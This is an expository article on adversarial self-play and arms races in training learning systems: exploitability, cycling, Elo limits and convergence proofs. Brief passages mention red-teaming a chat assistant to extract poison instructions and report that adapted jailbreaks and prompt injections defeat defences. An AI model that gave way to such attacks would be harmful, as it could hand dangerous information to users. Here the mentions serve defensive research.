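# Adversarial self-play and arms races in training learning systems

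## What it means to train against an opponent, and to make progress

Many machine-learning systems train against an opponent that tries to beat them or make them fail, rather than on a fixed set of examples. Each side changes in response to the other. An opponent that improves along with the learner keeps the task difficult but achievable. A contest also provides a score in fields, such as board games, where nobody can say in absolute terms how good a player is. A well-known weakness of this approach is that each side can keep beating the latest version of the other throughout training without either getting better overall.

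One source of opponents is self-play, in which an agent competes against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For example, a Go program might play thousands of games against a copy of its current version. An update then makes the winning side's moves more likely, and the updated program becomes the next opponent.

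In adversarial training of a classifier, the opponent is a program that searches for mistakes. For example, the classifier labels a photograph "cat", and the search program finds a small change to the pixels that flips the label to "toaster". The developers add the altered photograph to the training data with its correct label, retrain the classifier, and run the search on the new version.

In red-teaming, the opponents are often people. For example, a company asks testers to talk its chat assistant into explaining how to make a poison, retrains the assistant on the conversations in which they succeeded, and has them attack the retrained version. As with the classifier, the two sides have different jobs, since the attacker is rewarded for causing a failure and the defender for avoiding one.

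### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

In game theory, a game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so whatever one wins the other loses. A strategy is a complete rule for playing. A pure strategy fixes one action for each situation, and a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to several actions. A trained agent with frozen parameters is a strategy.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy carries a guarantee: on average it earns at least the value of the game, meaning the payoff that perfect play secures, whoever sits opposite. (Attack and defence fit the zero-sum mould only loosely. A chat assistant that refused every request would never lose to a tester, and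 nobody would use it.)

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it through the worst case: take the best response to the strategy, let the two play, and record how much less the strategy earns than the value of the game, averaged over the players' seats. For a whole set of strategies π, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

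e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

where n is the number of players, uᵢ(π) is what player i earns now, and the maximum runs over every strategy πᵢ′ to which player i could switch while the others, π₋ᵢ, stay as they are. The result is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In two-player zero-sum games the two definitions agree.

Rock-paper-scissors makes all of this concrete. Score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1:

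| Strategy | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent starts with rock and, at every step, trains until it plays the best response to its previous self. It moves to paper, then scissors, then rock again, so the fourth version is the same as the first. Each new version beats its predecessor in every round, but from the third version on, each also loses every round to the version two steps before it. A best-responding opponent can win one point per round from any version, the most the game allows, so exploitability stays at 1 throughout.

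The mixture in the last row cannot lose on average to any strategy, so its exploitability is 0. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) identifies it as the game's only Nash equilibrium. An intermediate case is a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, who loses an average of 0.25 a round to constant paper. The circling agent's exploitability never falls even that low, although its moves over any three successive versions average exactly a third each. The average strategy can be at the equilibrium while the current one keeps circling it, a pattern that recurs in the convergence proofs.

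Learners that change gradually also cycle, only more slowly. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of twenty rock-paper-scissors players against each other for 256 generations. Each player had a probability of playing each move, and high scorers produced mutated copies of themselves. Once one population favoured rock, the other shifted towards paper, and the two completed a full cycle in about 40 generations.

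Choosing the opponent differently can stop this cycling. Zhang and colleagues work through an example using double oracle, a method that keeps every earlier strategy and adds the best response to the equilibrium of that collection. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so it adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and the search ends because no response gains anything against that mixture. The agent that responded only to its last opponent met the same three strategies in the same order but kept cycling through them.

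### What a win rate against the latest opponent hides

A contest is transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. Self-play against the latest version relies on transitivity. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the assumption that a version that beats the last one must also beat all those before it. Without transitivity, a long run of local improvements can add up to no improvement at all. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) notes that this always happens in a fully cyclic game, because any gain against one opponent comes with an equal loss against others. The paper studies a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remember the last three rounds, and it classes even that game as highly but not fully cyclic. Most games have both transitive and cyclic elements, and the score against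 the latest opponent does not distinguish between them.

A second difficulty would remain even if every game were transitive. A learner's win rate depends on its own skill and its opponent's, and both change during training. The win rate can rise because the learner improved or because its opponent got worse, and it can stay flat because neither changed or because both improved at the same pace.

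Biologists call the second case the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Leigh Van Valen proposed the hypothesis in "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973). He had found in fossil records that a group's chance of extinction stays roughly constant however long the group has existed, and he explained this by supposing that as each species adapts, so do its competitors, predators and prey.

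A learner's score against its current opponents can fall even as the learner improves. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated robots, predators that chase and prey that flee, over 150,000 generations, using a method that discards changes helpful only against the current training opponents. The predators improved a good deal, but their score against their contemporaries fell during the run because the prey improved more. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against the prey of generation 10,000.

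An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack causes the failure it aims at. It is the attacker's win rate, so a fall in it is ambiguous in the same way. The defender may have become more robust in general, or it may have learned to block only the attacks that appeared in its training. The attacker may also have got worse, for instance by settling on a few tricks that no longer work (mode collapse). Defences that block only familiar attacks are a real concern for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the specific defence, get past defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (commands hidden in text that a model reads).

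### Three better tests

Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical), and opponents the agent has never met (global). The tests below proceed in that order, from local to global. "Accumulated progress" ought to mean progress that holds up in all of them.

The easiest test of progress is to save old versions and play the current agent against them. Playing every pair of agents gives an evaluation matrix, a table of their results. In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a graphic form that shades each cell by a current individual's margin of victory over an ancestral opponent. Steady progress should appear as a smooth gradation, with the oldest opponents losing most heavily. Regular cycling should appear as diagonal bands, where an agent beats recent opponents but loses to somewhat older ones.

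Real plots are messier. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 from the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten showed an irregular tartan pattern of blocks. None had the regular bands. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that either irregular cycling or random drift can produce the tartan, so the plot alone is not enough to tell which happened, although some researchers had read it as evidence of cycling.

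The larger weakness of this test is that ancestors are a narrow sample of possible opponents, and an agent can learn to beat them specifically. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier robot experiment in which each generation trained against an archive of past champions. The robots got steadily better against the archive but were less effective than robots that had evolved without one.

Developers can address this by testing against held-out opponents, such as agents from a separate training run, hand-written programs, or kinds of attack kept out of training. In the predator and prey study, the final robots from the filtering method scored significantly better against the final robots from a plain version without the filter than against opponents from their own method. Five runs of plain coevolution gave no evidence of historical or global progress.

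The main weakness of this test is the choice of held-out opponents. If they are weak, or come from the same training recipe and share its flaws, a good score means little. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* warns that fixed baselines can reward a brittle agent that exploits their particular flaws but is itself easy to exploit. Held-out opponents also become less useful once developers pick the agent that does best against them, because that selection indirectly makes them training opponents.

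The most demanding test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent only to beat it. Because the agent no longer changes, this is an ordinary single-agent problem, and standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can look for the best response. Timbers and colleagues ran this test in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. A strategy close to equilibrium beat a conventionally trained agent by 0.72 a game. Their trained exploiter won about 2.2 a game from the same agent, averaged over the two seats, and the exact best response would have won about 2.4. By the exact measure, the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random, though its result against the near-equilibrium strategy gave no sign of this.

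The test can also measure progress if it is run at intervals during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. In a three-player version of the game, newly trained exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions.

A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is. If it fails, the agent may be sound or the exploiter may be poor. In a simplified two-player Texas hold'em, for example, the method of Timbers and colleagues won only 69% of what can be won from a player who always calls, while a simple poker heuristic won 99%. Comparisons between agents can also depend on how strong the exploiter is. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), two of the agents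 trained by reinforcement learning looked harder to exploit than one trained by supervised learning when the exploiter was limited, but the difference became unclear with the best exploiters available.

Exploitability is also different from strength. A strong chess player with one losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest recording how much training the exploiter needed, which would distinguish the two. Agents can also be hard to exploit and still play badly. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, this would be true of a group of agents that play fixed moves and unite against any agent that deviates.

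### Four ways in which improvement fails to accumulate

"The arms race went nowhere" can describe several different faults, which call for different tests and different repairs.

| Failure | Example | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling: the learner returns to strategies it had abandoned | Rock, paper, scissors, rock | Earlier opponents: wins and losses alternate with the opponent's age |
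| Forgetting: the learner loses the ability to beat opponents it once beat | A chess program drilled on one opening stops coping with another | Earlier opponents: old victims start to win, and go on winning |
| Disengagement: one side wins every contest, and the training signal vanishes | A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whatever he tries | A score stuck at 0% or 100%, then a fresh best response to the winning side |
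| Narrow coverage: a defence holds only against the attacks seen in training | A classifier hardened against pixel noise fails on rotated images | Held-out attacks, or a freshly trained attacker |

Cycling and forgetting are the easiest pair to confuse, since in both the current agent loses to opponents that an earlier version could beat. Cycling comes from the game and the choice of opponent, and it can happen even to a learner with perfect memory. Simione and Nolfi describe it with four strategies. One population plays A, which beats B, so the other population switches from B to C. The first then switches to D, against which B is effective again, and soon both are back where they began. Each switch was the right response to the current opponent. Forgetting is a fault of the learner, and it can occur even in a perfectly transitive game, when training on new opponents overwrites skills that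 the learner no longer practices against old ones. Training one agent against all the old opponents at once helps to distinguish the two. If it can beat them all, the losses were due to forgetting. In rock-paper-scissors no such agent exists, and the best available result is a draw on average.

Disengagement shows up in the score against current opponents, which can look healthy during the other failures. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of this score "effectively meaningless", which is a little too strong, because a score stuck at its minimum or maximum does show that selection has no differences in score to act on. It doesn't show whether the winning side is unbeatable or just so far ahead that the loser can't find the counter-strategy from its current strategy. If a new opponent, trained from a different starting point or with partial credit for near misses, starts to win, then the winning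 side was beatable.

A learner can make real historical progress and still have narrow coverage. The archive-trained robots beat their ancestors by growing margins but generalised poorly, and a defender that remembers every attack it has met can have the same problem. Replaying old attacks prevents forgetting but doesn't broaden coverage, and only attacks from outside the training set can reveal that coverage is narrow.

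## How much of a game is a ranking and how much is a cycle

Self-play cannot cycle through the same strategies in a game with a strict ranking of players, but it can hardly avoid doing so in rock-paper-scissors. Chess, Go and StarCraft lie between these extremes, and several groups have tried to measure where.

### Splitting a table of results in two

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, by a team at DeepMind, describes a game with a function φ(v, w) that gives the result when agent v plays agent w. It is positive if v tends to win, negative if v tends to lose, and zero if the match is even. The game is zero-sum and both agents have the same options, so swapping them flips the sign:

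φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v)

A function with this property is antisymmetric. Subtracting a half from a win probability puts it in this form: a 90% chance of winning becomes +0.4 and a 10% chance becomes −0.4. (In chess or Go one side moves first, but averaging over one game with each colour restores the symmetry.)

At one extreme, every agent has a rating f, and the result of a match is the difference between two ratings:

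φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

The paper calls such a game transitive, but "additive" is a better word, because A's margin over C has to equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. These games are easy for a learner because raising f improves its results against every opponent by the same amount, so it could find the best agent by training against a single fixed opponent. Self-play also works, because it assumes that a version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones, which is true here.

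At the other extreme is the cyclic game, in which every agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents. The paper's example is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates measured from the centre, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from v counterclockwise to w. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced evenly around a circle play rock-paper-scissors, with more decisive results the farther they are from the centre. An agent at the centre draws with everybody.

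Self-play in the disc game cycles. Suppose the agents sit on a circle of radius 1 and each new version is 30 degrees clockwise of the last, so the thirteenth version is the same as the first. Each version beats its predecessor by 0.5 and the version three steps back by 1. It draws with the version six steps back and loses by 1 to the version nine steps back.

The decomposition theorem in the same paper shows that every game of this kind is the sum of one additive game and one cyclic game. For a finite set of agents, each agent's rating is its average result over the whole table, including a zero against itself. The differences between ratings give the additive part, and subtracting them from the table leaves the cyclic part.

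For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time.

| | against A | against B | against C | Rating (row sum ÷ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.067 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.067 |

| Pair | Result | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.4 | 0.067 | +0.333 |
| B against C | +0.4 | 0.067 | +0.333 |
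| A against C | −0.2 | 0.133 | −0.333 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors in which each win is worth one third. The squared results of the three pairings add up to 0.36, of which 0.027 comes from the ratings and 0.333 from the cycle. By that measure, the game is about 7% ranking and 93% cycle.

### A remainder without a cycle

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* that a game can be transitive in the ordinary sense, with a strict ranking of players, and still not be additive. The remainder therefore does not necessarily measure the amount of cycling in a game.

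A small change to the example shows the problem. Let A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, each 90% of the time. The ranking is plainly A, B, C, and nobody could train in circles among these three agents. The ratings come out as 0.267, 0 and −0.267. They explain 0.267 of A's margin over B and the same share of B's margin over C, which leaves 0.133 in each case. For A against C they predict a margin of 0.533, when the true one is 0.4. So there is a remainder of 0.133 with the same circular pattern as before, although the game has no cycle. (A margin of 0.533 would mean that A beats C 103% of the time, so these results could never have been additive.)

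Three agents form a real cycle only if the remainder is larger than the rating gap in every pairing where the two point to different winners. In both examples, the only such pairing is A against C. In the first, the remainder is 0.333 and the gap is 0.133, so C beats A. In the second, the remainder is 0.133 and the gap is 0.533, so A beats C and the ranking holds.

The size of the remainder also depends on the scoring scale. *Open-ended Learning* also allows scoring by log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which has no ceiling. If A beats B and B beats C at odds of 9 to 1, and A beats C at 81 to 1 (98.8% of the time), the remainder is zero on the log-odds scale, where the margins add up exactly, but 0.104 on the probability scale.

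If the remainder is zero on either scale, the agents in the table form no cycle. A positive remainder shows only that the results are not additive on that scale, and finding a cycle requires checking the results directly, for example for three agents where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Only cycles matter for self-play, because its premise holds in any strictly ranked game, whatever the margins.

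### What this means for Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess, and developers now use it widely to track game-playing programs. Each player has a number R, and the predicted chance that v beats w is

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵥ − R_w)/400))

In Elo's model, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. The log-odds of a win are proportional to the rating gap, so the model is the additive game on the log-odds scale. The win-probability curve flattens at both ends, which is why a badly matched opponent gives a learner so little signal.

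Elo ratings can put players in the wrong order even when a right order exists. Bertrand and colleagues describe a family of three-player games in which player 1 beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, while player 2 almost always beats player 3. Suppose those rates are 55% and 95%. Player 1 ought to rank first, since it has the edge over both opponents. But when every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings rank players by total score, and player 2 averages 1.40 wins per round (0.45 + 0.95) to player 1's 1.10. Player 2's rating is therefore about 77 points higher, which implies that player 1 has a 39% chance of beating player 2, when the actual rate is 55%.

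A rating therefore depends on the pool of opponents. *Open-ended Learning* gives a table for rock-paper-scissors with a second copy of scissors. The copy adds no new choice to the game, but rock now beats two entries instead of one, so its average result rises from 0 to +0.25, and paper's falls to −0.25. Similarly, if a developer keeps many near-copies of one agent in the pool, the agents that happen to beat that one will look strong.

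A rating is most misleading when it is based only on games against the immediate predecessor. In the disc game above, each version scores 0.5 against the last, which corresponds to winning 75% of the time, or a lead of 191 Elo points. After twelve steps, the agent is identical to the one that started, but its rating has risen by about 2,290 points.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength and a consistency. Their formula multiplies the gap in strength by the consistency of both players, so a player who beats everyone by a little can have the highest strength and a low consistency. This puts the three players above in the right order. The method builds on the disc game. They prove that the log-odds in any table of results are a sum of disc games, each of which is either a strict ranking, if the players all lie to one side of the centre, or a single loop through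 all the players, if they surround it. At most one disc game in the sum can be a ranking, and they classify the whole game as transitive if that one is the largest.

This test is better than measuring the size of a remainder, but it still describes only the largest component, so a game can pass it and still contain cycles.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* proposes that the games people like to play mix ranking and cycles in a similar way, which can be pictured as a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. Very few strategies lose to everything, so the top comes to a point at the bottom. It is wide at middling skill, where there are many styles, each good against some and bad against others. Near perfect play, style matters less and the top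 narrows again.

The argument for the wide middle is a theorem about hidden signals. If each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves before the game is decided, two players can first exchange identity numbers, then look up in a shared table which of them should win, and play so that this player does. With n bits there are 2ⁿ identities, so the game contains every possible pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, including one cycle through all of them. In Go, the order in which a player fills half of the board can carry about 1,000 bits, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies.

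No human plays in this way, and the strategies in question are poor, since they spend most of the game signalling and sometimes lose on purpose. The theorem shows that complex games contain huge cycles, but it doesn't show that a learner would ever meet them. For that the paper turns to measurement, with a procedure that it calls Nash clustering:

1. Play every pair of strategies against each other and put the results in a table.
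2. Find the Nash equilibrium of that table. If there are several, take the one that spreads its probability most evenly.
3. Put every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster.
4. Delete those strategies and repeat with the rest until none remain.

The order of the clusters represents skill, and the size of each cluster represents non-transitivity. In the first example above, where C upsets A, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so all three belong to one cluster. In the second example, the equilibrium is A alone, then B once A is removed, then C, so each forms its own cluster. These clusters correctly show no cycle, even though the decomposition left a remainder in this example.

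The paper proves that some mix of a cluster's members at least breaks even against any later cluster, though a single member can still lose to a strategy in a later cluster. Because of draws, agents can share a cluster without being part of any cycle. This happens when two agents always draw with each other and beat everyone else. Perfect tic-tac-toe players, for example, always draw with each other. The paper acknowledges that choosing the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly may make the upper part of the shape heavier than it needs to be.

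### How many opponents a learner needs

The width of the top determines how many opponents a learner has to keep training against. The clearest result is for an idealised game with strict layers, where every strategy in a layer beats every strategy in the layers below. The learner keeps a population of fixed size and at each step replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current ones. The new strategy can't come from below the best layer reached so far, because it would lose to the members in that layer. It can come from the same layer, but only a limited number of times in a row, because eventually no strategy in that layer beats the whole population.

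*Spinning Tops* proves that such a learner, once past the widest layer, reaches the top if its population is at least as large as the best layer it has reached. A learner still below the widest layer needs a population as large as that layer. In a strictly ranked game, every layer holds a single strategy, so one opponent is enough and plain self-play works.

Real games don't have strict layers, and for them the paper has a weaker result. If the population contains an entire Nash cluster, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. A larger population helps only if it covers more of the styles at the current level, so fifty copies of rock are no better than one. The result also doesn't extend to the next step, when the learner has to cover a new cluster. Calculating the required population size is impractical because finding the width of the widest layer means searching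 the whole game tree, and anyone who could do that could solve the game outright.

The result suggests that a learner that starts well, for example by first imitating human experts, can train against fewer opponents, because it starts above the widest part of the spinning top.

### Measurements with programs

*Spinning Tops* reports measurements on nine games. Eight are small board games: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. The ninth is the video game StarCraft II.

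Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ pure strategies, so the team had to sample. For each board game they built 2,000 players. Most used a standard search of the game tree up to nine moves deep and, where the search found no answer, chose a move using one of 50 random seeds. Another 150 used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating continuations. Nearly half of the 2,000 searched for ways to lose, so that the bottom of the shape would include some players. Each pair played twice, once with each side moving first. After the team removed players with identical results, an average of about 1,000 per game remained.

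All nine games showed the spinning top, but several artificial games did not. One of these is Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide equal budgets over several fields, and each field goes to whoever put more on it. With ten coins and three fields, (5, 5, 0) beats (0, 4, 6), which beats (6, 0, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0). In Blotto, the clusters kept growing with skill. Any division of the coins is as good as the same division in another order, so a strong player has to switch unpredictably among all the orders.

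The team also tested the claim about population size. They started with a population of the weakest strategies in each table and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through the same strategies. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best strategies in almost all of the experiments. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo's formula.

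Some of the spinning-top shape comes from how the team built the players. A deeper search leaves fewer moves to the random seed, so the strong players had less room to differ from the start, and the players that tried to lose supplied the lower tip. An appendix to the paper produces the same shape with a simple random model, which draws each strategy's strength from a bell curve and adds random noise to every pairing. The shape appears because most strategies have middling strength, and noise makes more cycles where many strategies have similar strength. Any game with many average strategies and some random variation between pairings would look like this.

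The StarCraft II data are a special case, drawn from 900 agents produced in training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. Nobody built agents that tried to lose, but the bottom tip still appeared because DeepMind trained later agents to beat the early ones and never trained the early ones to defend themselves. The paper acknowledges that the data may reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

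For tic-tac-toe, the team calculated without sampling how many bits players can signal if they must follow a search of a given depth. This gives a lower bound on the length of the longest cycle, which fell quickly as the depth increased. The result supports the narrowing towards the top more directly than the sampled tables do, although it is only a lower bound and covers one very small game.

### Measurements from human play

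Human games avoid the problem of artificial players. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used games from the online chess servers Lichess (2013 to 2020) and Free Internet Chess Server (2019). They describe their data as over a billion games, but their procedure samples 120,000 Lichess games from each month, or about 1.4 million a year.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang sorted players into narrow bands of Elo rating and treated each band as one strategy, since no two people play the same strategy. They made a table of the average score between every two bands, over both colours, then measured the Nash clusters and counted cycles of three bands. In every year, both measures peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side. Most players have ratings in that range, and the researchers suggest that people may get stuck there because they face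 so many styles at once.

Noise and filled-in data could explain at least part of this. Each rating band contains players of every style, so a cycle among bands is not a cycle among styles. Two bands 20 points apart have an expected margin of about 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the random error only becomes that small after around 300 games. With fewer games, chance often decides which band comes out ahead, and chance results produce cycles. Where two bands never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the cell with Elo's prediction, and a table of Elo predictions can't contain a cycle. Such cells are probably most common at the extremes, where there are few players. Simulating players who follow Elo's formula exactly, with the same number of games in each cell, would show how much of the spinning top remains after accounting for noise and filled-in cells.

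Bertrand and colleagues studied individual players instead of bands. Their chess data contain more than 4.7 million Lichess games between more than 40,000 players, with one side rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest component was a strict ranking. Their StarCraft II data contain over 1.7 million tournament games between 20,000 players. The result was less clearly a ranking than in chess, even with more than 200 games per pair, but they still class both games as transitive.

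This study and the earlier chess study mostly looked at players of different skill levels, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Players above 2200 are far above the band where Sanjaya and colleagues found the cycles, and the spinning-top hypothesis predicts that games at that level are close to a pure ranking. Results from strong players who often meet are too narrow a basis for concluding that "real-world games are transitive", and the bulge at 1300 to 1700 is likewise weak evidence of clashing styles.

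The evidence for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, is weaker. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the method of rating bands to just over 10,000 human games and again found a spinning top. That is very little data for such a table, since 50 bands would give 1,225 pairings with about eight games each. The formula printed for the missing cells also uses half the width of each band where it should use the midpoint. This may be a misprint, but if the formula was used as printed and the bands are equally wide, it would turn every missing pairing into a draw and enlarge the clusters.

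Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three successive versions of a xiangqi program trained by self-play. The first pairing ended 62% to 38% and the second 54% to 46%. The third result, as printed, contradicts the first, presumably because the colours labelling the versions were mixed up. Each pair played at least 100 games. In 100 games between equal players, a given player would score 54% or better about a quarter of the time, so the second link in the cycle may be due to chance.

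In a more informative experiment, they trained a second program, JiangJun, against an equilibrium mixture of past versions, and then trained new opponents to exploit each program. These exploiters won 25.53% of their games against the self-play program and 8.41% against JiangJun. We would expect this difference if cycles had held self-play back. But JiangJun was also the stronger program, with an 85% chance of beating the self-play program late in training, and any stronger program is harder for an exploiter with limited training to beat.

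### How a sample can hide a cycle

Noise can make cycles appear where none exist. Real cycles can also go unnoticed when the sample of agents is too small. Someone who has seen only rock and paper will conclude that paper is better. Similarly, an agent that seems to lose to everything may be part of a cycle that includes agents nobody has found. *Open-ended Learning* concludes that no finite set of agents can determine the structure of the full game without further assumptions about that structure.

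The disc game is purely cyclic, but agents that all lie in one half of the disc form a perfect ranking. If n agents are placed at random, the chance that some half contains all of them is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75% for three agents, 31% for five and 2% for ten.

Agents from a training run are a worse sample than random ones, because each version starts from the last and resembles it. When self-play moved around the disc in steps of 30 degrees, each of the first six versions beat all of its predecessors. A developer who stopped there and played every version against every other would have seen only progress. The seventh version only drew with the first, and the eighth lost to it.

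More games between the same agents would not help, because the missing information is about agents that are not in the table. *Open-ended Learning* suggests training against random mixtures of opponents, which would eventually find the missing strategies, though it is unclear how soon. The best Go programs seemed to have reached a skill level where few cycles remain, until researchers trained attackers that beat them but still lost to human amateurs.

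## Proofs about learning rules that circle instead of settling

A game full of cycles can still have an equilibrium, and a learner that reached it would have no reason to change its strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the best-responding agent never got there because it switched entirely to a new move at every step. Shifting probabilities a little at a time does not guarantee convergence either. Mathematicians have proved that under several of the most widely used learning rules of this kind, the players circle the equilibrium or drift away from it, even in two-player zero-sum games. Other rules do settle, but the proofs rest on assumptions that large training runs often fail to meet.

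### The smallest case

One player chooses a number x and the other chooses a number y. The first tries to minimize f(x, y) = xy, and the second tries to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product by moving alone.

Suppose both players follow the gradient, so that each moves in the direction that improves its own result fastest, by an amount proportional to a step size η:

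x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives the squared distance from equilibrium after the step. The cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

So every step takes the players farther away. From distance 1 with η = 0.1, they complete about one and a half laps in 100 steps and end at distance 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the same journey takes 1,000 steps and ends at a distance of 1.05. In continuous time, x changes at rate −y and y at rate x. So x² + y² changes at rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, and the players trace a circle. If the players take turns instead of moving together, they also stop drifting outward, but they stay on an ellipse, along which x² + y² − ηxy is constant, and never settle.

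The extragradient method adds a rehearsal. Both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, measure the gradient there, and apply it from their original position:

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y′ = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

The cross terms cancel again, and

x′² + y′² = [(1 − η²)² + η²](x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²)

The factor is below 1 for any step size between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the players move from distance 1 to about 0.61 in 100 steps. The method works because the gradient at the rehearsed position points slightly inward.

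Extragradient needs two gradient measurements per step. The optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it takes each trial step using the gradient measured at the previous trial point. It also ends at about 0.6 in this example.

Both methods lose much of their advantage when the gradients are noisy, as they are whenever a learner estimates them from a sample of games or images. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, point out that convergence then requires further measures, such as reducing the noise or choosing the step sizes specially. Shrinking the steps over time, the usual response to noise, can also prevent convergence. The inward pull is proportional to η², so steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on provide only a finite total pull. Even with exact gradients, extragradient players who start at distance 1 with these steps end up circling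 at about 0.74, while ordinary gradient players end up at about 1.92.

### Recurrence in zero-sum games

In the game xy the players can run off to infinity, which probabilities can't do. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that circling also occurs in games with a finite number of actions. Their theorem covers a whole family of rules known as "follow the regularized leader". Each player keeps a running total, s, of what each action would have earned so far, and plays the mixture p that maximises

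⟨s, p⟩ − h(p)

The first term is the total payoff the mixture would have earned. The second, the regulariser, penalises lopsided mixtures, which stops the player from jumping straight to the action that looks best. With an entropy penalty, the rule becomes multiplicative weights, which raises an action's probability exponentially with its payoff. A quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

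The theorem assumes two players, a zero-sum game, continuous time, and an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability. Under those conditions, almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning the players return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. The players may use different penalties.

The proof shows that a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, when measured in differences between the running totals, so it can't shrink to a single point. It also shows that a measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant, which keeps the motion bounded. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that any bounded motion that preserves volume keeps returning to its starting region.

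In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a learner using multiplicative weights plays a copy of itself in continuous time, the product of its three probabilities never changes. If the learner starts with a probability of one half for rock and one quarter each for paper and scissors, the product stays at 1/32, and each probability swings between about 0.19 and 0.50 forever. The learner's exploitability swings between about 0.13 and 0.27.

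When no interior equilibrium exists, Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses, then keep shifting among the rest. The players settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. A game in which one strategy beats all the others meets that condition, so the theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that self-play is safe when strategies form a strict ranking.

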